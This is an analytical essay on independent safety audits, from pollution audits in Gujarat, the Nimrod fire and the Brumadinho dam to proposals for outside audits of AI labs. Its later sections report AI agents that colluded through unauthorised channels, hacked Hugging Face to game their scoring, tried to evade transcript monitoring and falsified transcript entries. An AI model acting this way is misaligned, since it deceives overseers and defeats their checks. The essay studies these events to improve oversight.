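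The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who cheated. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the system in 2009 and 2010:

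- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these re-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

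The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors. The researchers left only the auditors' access unchanged. Auditors in both groups still arranged their visits in advance, so any plant could run its filters harder on the day.

Even if each reading has only a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who repeatedly invents readings will probably have at least one re-checked. An auditor who invented one reading at each of ten plants would have an 11% chance of avoiding every re-check, assuming the re-checks were independent.

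### False readings and cleaner plants

At the plants that chose their own auditors, the reports were largely made up. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of the plants over the legal limit, while re-checks found 59% over it. The auditors also placed a suspiciously high 73% of the plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

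Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who wanted only to please clients would have reported the true figures. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors instead reported figures just under the limit because this cost less than measuring properly.

The new system made the reports far more accurate. The table covers eight air and water pollutants. Its first two rows are the researchers' estimates, and the last row is calculated from them, assuming auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist.

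| | Plants that chose and paid their auditors | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a reading the auditors passed was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

On the same assumption, the auditors' detection rate was about 35% under the old system and 86% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, where their income no longer depended on the plant. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

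About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Nearly all the clear improvement was in waste water. Air pollution fell less, and the drop was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants improved most, and they had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

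The size of the average drop depends partly on extremely high readings from several plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and remained borderline significant. They argue for keeping the extreme readings because those plants had a history of violations and high readings on other dates.

Under both the old and new systems, roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit report in a given year. Some claimed the rule didn't apply to them, and some had closed.

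### Why nobody can credit one part

Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no re-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't randomly assigned. An assigned auditor on a very low fee might still skip the measurements.

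Two findings offer some evidence about how the separate parts of the new system worked. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in January. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing and something else might have changed that month. They also found that auditors whose work at an ordinary plant had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. They call this evidence tentative.

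If a government paid auditors from a central fund but still let plants choose them, it couldn't cite the Gujarat experiment as proof that its scheme would work.

### From chimney readings to major accidents

Some safety checks, like pollution readings, can be repeated by a second team. If an auditor reports that a chlorine valve closed in 9 seconds and another team times it at 21 seconds a week later, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. A regulator could assign auditors to chlorine plants at random, pay them from a fund and repeat one valve test in five.

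But violations were common in Gujarat, which made dishonest auditors easy to catch. About 44% of the readings at the ordinary plants were actually over the limit, so if an auditor passed everything, six random re-checks would have a 97% chance of including a violation. If only 5% of critical controls are faulty, it takes 59 re-checks to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one. A regulator that oversees a few dozen chlorine plants might have to collect re-checks for years before it could tell a careless auditor from a good one.

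Other judgements can't be checked against a second reading. An auditor may conclude that a hazard study has covered every way a storage tank could fail. If a second auditor disagrees, it could take thousands of years of operation to show who was right. Paying auditors to agree with each other would reward them for guessing what their colleagues would write. It is safer to check the parts of the judgement that can be checked, such as whether the study considers a loss of cooling, and to accept that the rest is opinion.

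Planted faults are another way to check the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman, who proposed a contract in which the employer secretly changes something and pays the monitor according to whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to do this because pollution varies enough naturally, but a planted fault could be useful for a shut-off valve that always passes its tests, since those results don't vary.

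Better incentives also help only if the auditor can find out the truth. In Gujarat, an auditor could take a measurement to find out whether a plant broke the limit. The engineers who relied on a single nail test for the Boeing 787 battery seem to have believed its result, so they would have made the same mistake if they had been paid a fixed fee from a central pool.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he attributed the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, and it had no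 fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up only a few years before the fire, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it missed the key dangers, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

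He blamed all three organisations and named ten individuals. His criticism of QinetiQ is the most useful for anyone hiring an outside checker. He found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, had sent someone poorly briefed to the decisive meeting, and had given its approval without reading BAE's reports.

QinetiQ worked for the ministry, not for the manufacturer whose analysis it was supposed to check. That is a better arrangement than most outside auditors have, although the ministry's project team had helped to produce the safety case and presumably wanted to finish it. Assigning the adviser at random and paying it from a central fund would not have made it read the reports. Someone needed to check QinetiQ's work, which would have taken little effort. The ministry could have asked which documents QinetiQ had examined and what it had found wrong with them. The safety case was full of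 errors, so if QinetiQ could not name one, the ministry would have had reason to doubt its review.

Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years. If everyone else treats the safety case as a formality, an outsider who knows less about the aircraft may well go along with them, even though outsiders are supposed to be free of such assumptions.

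### The certified dam at Brumadinho

Vale's dam at Brumadinho had a stability certificate from an outside firm when it collapsed in January 2019. The firm, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, had issued it about four months earlier. Vale had to submit such declarations to the Brazilian authorities. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn babies.

Vale chose and paid the certifier, TÜV SÜD. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, an engineer at TÜV SÜD's subsidiary doubted that the dam would pass and predicted that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. Brazilian prosecutors alleged that Vale had already replaced another firm that would not declare the dam stable. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, the central accusation against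 TÜV SÜD is that its engineers switched to new and faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to declare the dam stable. TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility.

More than seven years later, the courts have still not settled who was to blame.

| Proceedings | Who is involved | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial in Brazil | 17 defendants, including employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD | Hearings began in February 2026, with dates set until May 2027 |
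| Criminal investigation in Munich | Prosecutors examining TÜV SÜD's role | In May 2026, prosecutors expected to finish by the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Civil claims in Munich | About 1,400 claimants seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD | After three days of hearings in May 2026, evidence from a technical expert and witnesses was still to come |

The Brazilian case took six years to reach its first hearing. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged two companies and 16 people in early 2020, but disputes over which court should hear the case lasted until December 2022, according to *Factsheet Brumadinho* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that campaigns for the victims. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026) gives the current number of defendants. In *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), ECCHR complains that the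 Munich prosecutors had yet to decide on charges.

The civil case had its first hearing in September 2021. The claimants then were the municipality of Brumadinho and one victim's family, according to Reuters' *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* (2021). The later figures come from the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). The firm's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) describes the May hearing as progress, but the court has not ruled that TÜV SÜD is liable.

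An owner who can replace the certifier can turn a fairly strict check into a weak one. Suppose each of four firms would refuse to certify a dangerous dam 70% of the time, and they judge independently. If the owner keeps asking until one signs, the chance that the dam goes uncertified falls from 70% to 24%. The regulator then receives one certificate and may never learn that other firms refused.

Random assignment would prevent this. Where that is impossible, the law could require owners to report every firm they approach or dismiss, and require the firms to send their conclusions directly to the regulator. Certifiers could also fix their calculation method and pass mark before they see the results. A later change might still be justified, but the regulator would know about it and could ask why.

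The threat of a lawsuit is supposed to keep certifiers honest even when the client pays them. At Brumadinho, the claimants have been waiting since 2019. An engineer deciding whether to certify the dam in September 2018 would have had to weigh annoying the client that week against a lawsuit that would come only if the dam failed and might last a decade.

### What random inspections did for injuries

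Government inspectors avoid client pressure because companies neither choose nor pay them. California chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection at random, and *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

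Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections had reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival. This is much better evidence than most research on audits provides, because the workplaces were selected at random. Inspectors otherwise often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there, which makes inspected workplaces look dangerous.

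The study measured what happened after inspections, so it doesn't show how much inspectors missed. Managers may have fixed the faults an inspector found, or improved safety because a fine had frightened them. A private auditor who can't fine anyone might therefore have less effect. The plants in Gujarat were also responding to a regulator with the power to punish them, since it could cut off their electricity.

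It also can't show whether inspections prevent major accidents. If each workplace had a major accident once in 1,000 years, 409 workplaces would have about two in five years, and a drop to one couldn't be distinguished from chance. A trial would need more than 9,000 plants in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the accident rate. A fall in injuries doesn't suggest that major accidents became less likely either, as Longford and Texas City showed.

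### The American fight over compulsory audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency has been trying for a decade to decide whether to require chemical plants to use outside auditors. Its Risk Management Program covers plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, which normally audit their own compliance.

| Year | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Required third-party audits in some circumstances, with compliance due in 2021 or 2022 |
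| 2019 | Rescinded the requirement before it took effect |
| 2024 | Brought it back, with compliance due by 10 May 2027 |
| 2025 | Announced in March that it would reconsider the 2024 rule |
| 2026 | Proposed in February to rescind or narrow the requirement |

Under the 2024 rule, a plant that has had a reportable accident must use a third party for its next compliance audit. The agency, or a state that runs the programme, can also order such an audit if it sees dangerous conditions. A "cooling-off" period restricts the auditor's other dealings with the company, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

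In 2024 the EPA argued that the new safeguards as a whole would protect people near plants in industries with high accident rates. According to its summary of the rule, they should reduce how often chemicals escape. The Baker panel's criticism of BP for relying on internal auditors supports the audit requirement in particular. It also makes sense to send an outsider to a plant that has just had an accident, since its own auditors have probably missed something. Bennett-Steele (2026) reports in *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule on industrial chemical* that Emma Cheuse of the legal charity Earthjustice accused the agency of "going backward on safety" when it proposed rolling back the rule.

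Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, disagreed in the same article, calling the 2024 changes "an egregious overreach". The agency had already said in 2019, as quoted by Mondaq, that it no longer considered outside audits and several related measures "reasonable or practicable". It now argues, in the Office of Management and Budget entry for the proposal, that the programme should match the workplace safety rule for chemical plants and drop burdens where no specific data show a reduction in accidents. It estimates that the whole proposal, which covers 14 subjects, would save about $235 million to $242 million a year, so dropping outside audits alone must save less.

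The agency also points out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This 45% drop is too large to be chance, and it happened while plants were free to audit themselves, so accidents can fall without compulsory outside audits. But self-audits may not have caused the fall, and outside audits might have prevented some of the remaining 81.

The complaint about missing data is fair, but nobody can have data on how the requirement affects accidents. The agency has adopted it twice, yet it has never applied to any plant. The agency's settlements with companies that break the rules may offer some relevant evidence. National Law Review notes that these settlements still use third-party audits, so the agency could compare those plants with similar ones that audited themselves.

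The Gujarat experiment is weaker support for the 2024 rule than the rule's supporters might hope. The plants with the false readings already had compulsory third-party audits, and they chose and paid the auditors, as American companies would under the rule. American auditors may well be more careful, particularly if they fear lawsuits. But the experiment is evidence for changing how outside auditors are chosen and paid, and the 2024 rule changes little about either, so supporters who take the experiment seriously should want a stronger rule.

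The proposal offers two options. One would rescind the requirement. The other would keep it only for plants with two reportable accidents in five years, and would end it after ten years. According to Mondaq, the proposal would also remove the cooling-off period and agencies' power to order an audit.

Requiring a second accident would trigger far fewer outside audits. A plant that averages one reportable accident every ten years has a 39% chance of at least one in five years, but only a 9% chance of two or more. Either way, the audit would usually come only after an accident. The chlorine plant with the rusted valve could run for decades without one, and its first might be the toxic cloud. Under the 2024 rule, an outsider could get there in time only if an official already suspected dangerous conditions and ordered an audit.

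EPA published its proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, on 24 February 2026. By 7 August, the public comment period had closed and lawyers expected a final rule later in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The deadline of 10 May 2027 still stands unless the agency finishes that rule in time, so a plant that has had a reportable accident has to plan for an outside auditor, even though it may never need to hire one.

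## Outside audits of AI labs

Some American chemical plants may soon have to admit an outside auditor after an accident, but AI labs have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders in and on what terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. They worked under confidential contracts, and labs frequently updated their systems without inviting outsiders to evaluate them again.

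### What would count as an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose something much more demanding. They define a frontier AI auditor as a third party who verifies a lab's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both jobs require access to non-public information. Someone who spends a month trying to get dangerous answers out of a public chatbot may discover a serious problem, but can't tell whether the lab followed its own rules before releasing the chatbot.

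The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would also cover the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about the part it examined and still mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Auditors might study a lab's best-known model and overlook a riskier one that only its staff use. They might test a system just before the lab connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous when combined. A lab may also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

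An audit limited to OpenAI's public products in July 2026 would have missed the research model behind most of that month's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

Auditors would therefore also look at the lab's computing hardware and how the lab uses it. If a large block of chips was busy for six weeks and nobody can say what it was doing, the lab may have trained a model that isn't on the auditors' list. Similarly, an auditor at the chlorine plant who finds a new gasket on a pipe asks for the permit.

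### Four levels of assurance

A "clean audit" of an AI lab could mean three weeks of sending prompts to one model or three years of reading internal messages. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors would state which one they worked at.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What a clean result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through prompts and replies, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; models nobody mentioned; any deliberate concealment |
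| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, all relevant staff and decisions, and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
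| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company says at face value. They can notice that a model writes working attack code, or that a policy contradicts a procedure. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the lab's own evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described, and check that they are testing the model customers get. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. Only the two highest levels are designed to catch a lab trying to deceive its auditors.

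In an invented example, a lab has a 20% chance of a serious weakness that nobody is hiding and a 5% chance of one that its managers are concealing. An AAL-1 audit catches half of the unhidden weaknesses but only one in twenty of the concealed ones. After a clean result, the chance of an unhidden weakness falls to about 11%, while the chance of a concealed one rises slightly to 5.3%. According to the proposal itself, AAL-1 can't detect intentional concealment, so a clean result at that level should not reassure anyone whose main worry is dishonesty.

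Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so cost alone is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1.

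The small planted-fault test on Anthropic's model is a reason to move beyond AAL-1 quickly. The team that failed had only prompts and replies, which are most of what an AAL-1 auditor gets.

The lower levels also require less independence. Auditors at AAL-1 only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 they need a cooling-off period between jobs in the industry and in auditing, and income from more than one source. Only AAL-3 and above require someone other than the lab to pay the auditor. For the next few years, the proposal would therefore allow labs to pay their auditors directly, as in Gujarat, where this arrangement produced so many false readings. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, as well as standard contracts to stop labs from shopping for a lenient one.

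### Who would check the auditors

If labs can choose among auditors, a firm that asks for less access and reports fewer problems will be cheaper and more pleasant to work with. A dam owner in Brazil allegedly replaced one certifier with another for this reason. Competition would lower the quality of audits unless someone outside the market sets a minimum standard.

The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At the higher levels, an oversight body would also receive the full, unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself.

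Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to government audits. They argue that most governments can't hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and that it is safer not to give one institution all the power to judge AI companies. Their preferred arrangement is the usual one in finance, but they admit that its record there is mixed. Auditors missed huge frauds at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard, and conflicts of interest persisted even after American reforms.

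Three of the paper's contributors worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and others worked at similar organisations. They know the subject better than most people, but their organisations would gain work and influence if labs or legislators adopted the plan.

### Objections to the plan

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest problem to solve quickly. A good auditor has to understand how models are trained, how computer networks are attacked and how companies make decisions. Much of the published outside work on labs' risk reports comes from METR, whose *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. That money will pay for more staff, but it can't produce experienced auditors in a few months. Accreditation and teams assembled from several organisations would help, but they could make the shortage worse at first, because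 an accreditation body needs experts too.

Labs also worry that audits could expose their secrets, since an auditor with a copy of a model's weights is one more target for thieves. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents of its own from that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed the organisation's public-facing systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Having auditors work in the lab's offices on the lab's computers reduces the risk of leaks, but it lets the lab see what they are looking at, so they need somewhere private to run their tests. Brundage and colleagues also describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which secure hardware protected both sides' information, though only on small systems outside normal use.

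Auditors need criteria, but those for AI are unsettled. Where no outside standard exists, auditors have to check a lab against its own safety framework. A lab can then pass by writing vague rules, or by setting the threshold for a stronger safeguard so high that no model reaches it. The proposal acknowledges that audits are of little use without meaningful standards and incentives to follow them. Waiting for finished standards would be a mistake, though, because auditors can already check factual claims, such as that a test barrier blocks internet connections.

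Finally, a lab may change its model before the report comes out. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore visit periodically, return for each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for filters and settings that can change overnight. Every conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse when one of them fails. For example, if an auditor cleared a model on the condition that it had no internet access, the clearance would end the day the lab connected it.

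### The Hugging Face investigation

The best public example of outsiders checking a lab's account of a serious failure is the investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During a hacking test in July, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and together broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal itself. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, it said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they had compromised more of OpenAI's systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It released a technical report in late August, the same week as the outside analysis, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

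Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the outside analysis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Most had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also worked hard to get past a check of their transcripts that OpenAI had not switched on.

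About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual filters against hacking. This account of the agents' conduct is much fuller than one outsiders could have produced from Hugging Face's logs.

### Who decided what the investigators could ask

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what they had been told to do, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. One question, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

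These exclusions matter because OpenAI had an earlier warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal software system. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused a number of evaluations, replaced the affected system with a fresh copy, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. None of the seven questions covered who approved the restart, what evidence they had seen, or whether anyone first tested the barrier between agents, all of which an auditor would want to know.

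The investigators originally had two days in OpenAI's offices, at the end of July. They worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits in August and gave them a much broader set of transcripts. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. They write that the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and changed their report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the original plan would have ended their work after two days.

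*How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which METR published in July 2026, gives a standard for comparison. The Decoder summarises the access the paper calls for.

| What METR thinks a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model, which OpenAI had locked away |
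| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for earlier signs | Nothing on training, which was out of scope |

Without the research model, they couldn't rerun the situation with small changes to see what would have stopped the agents. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents led it to withdraw a confident claim about what its models believed, so similar experiments could have changed the conclusions here too.

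### How far to trust the result

The investigators tested their evidence more carefully than most safety auditors do. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But OpenAI had found most of those transcripts by searching for mentions of the same board. Agents that communicated only by other routes would be missing from both the board and the transcripts, so this test wouldn't reveal them. The investigators did find some communication outside the board and judged it a small minority.

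They also had more to read than three people could get through in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. So they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

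The AI analysts made mistakes, including a large omission from a draft chart that nobody noticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out deliberate deception either, since the same model had taken part in the attack. They found small-scale falsified entries in about 7% of transcripts and say their search probably missed others. An auditor with this much material should probably use a model from a different company and plant some false entries to test whether it notices them.

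METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it still depended on OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the report to quoting 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone. The investigators write that the report discloses any other redaction important to their conclusions.

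In a footnote, they add that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for telling readers. But an investigator who refuses a fee still isn't fully independent if the company can decline to invite them again. Air accident investigators don't have this problem, because an airline can't refuse them entry.

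The two August reports also confirm each other less fully than their joint appearance might suggest. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outsiders' work, and the outsiders relied on data that OpenAI had collected. They did not see the company's report before it came out or check its claims. The outside report is strong evidence of how the agents behaved in those few days, but it does not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate.

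### Reviews of labs' own risk reports

Outsiders have more often reviewed a lab's written case that its models are safe. The lab makes its own argument in the risk report, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports it. METR began doing this for Anthropic in October 2025, with a report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR saw unredacted internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

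A review can be much more limited than that. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They call their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a lab's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't find out whether the safeguards it describes work.

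Testing the safeguard reveals more. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a Redwood employee, which also found several. METR lists both exercises among its updates. Two tests are too few to say much about the industry, but both found faults, which suggests that a review without such an attack misses a lot.

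Most reviews have covered a single company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Wider participation makes it harder for the least careful lab to avoid attention by staying out.

### A disagreement with Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic considers whether its models could take over much of the work of AI research. If they could, new abilities might arrive faster than the company could build safeguards for them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the models.

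METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. One missing answer was counted as a "no" in the summary. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do the whole job.

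METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed based only on what Anthropic presented. This result is more helpful than a simple pass, which would have hidden the weak method. Anthropic might then have used the same method on a later model and reached the wrong answer.

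The next disagreement was sharper. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be true, because such a threshold should trigger attention before a danger becomes serious. A lab that recognises late that it has crossed the threshold loses time to prepare, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

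The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation for which METR had unusually good access. METR found that scores on Anthropic's main measure of model ability had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but this part of METR's evidence was weaker because it came from informal polls and interviews, a kind of evidence METR had criticised in May.

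Readers can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The redactions are more of a problem because much of this evidence was ambiguous, and another expert might have read it differently.

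Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety framework.

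His second reason is a good one, since a safety audit shouldn't spread the danger it is investigating. But that doesn't mean only METR and Anthropic should see the evidence. An oversight body with the power to read unredacted reports could have a second team examine the same data and publish only whether that team agreed.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Evaluators who are there every day could watch the company make decisions that an auditor visiting for a few weeks has to reconstruct from the minutes.

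By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes the company's three tiers.

| Tier | Evaluator in October 2026 | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
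| 2 | None named | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions |
| 3 | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can redact only narrow categories of information defined in advance. These terms are much better than those for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which was published five days later but arranged under older rules.

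Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The scheme is less independent than that, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. The safeguard would be stronger if Anthropic had to give public notice and reasons before ending the arrangement.

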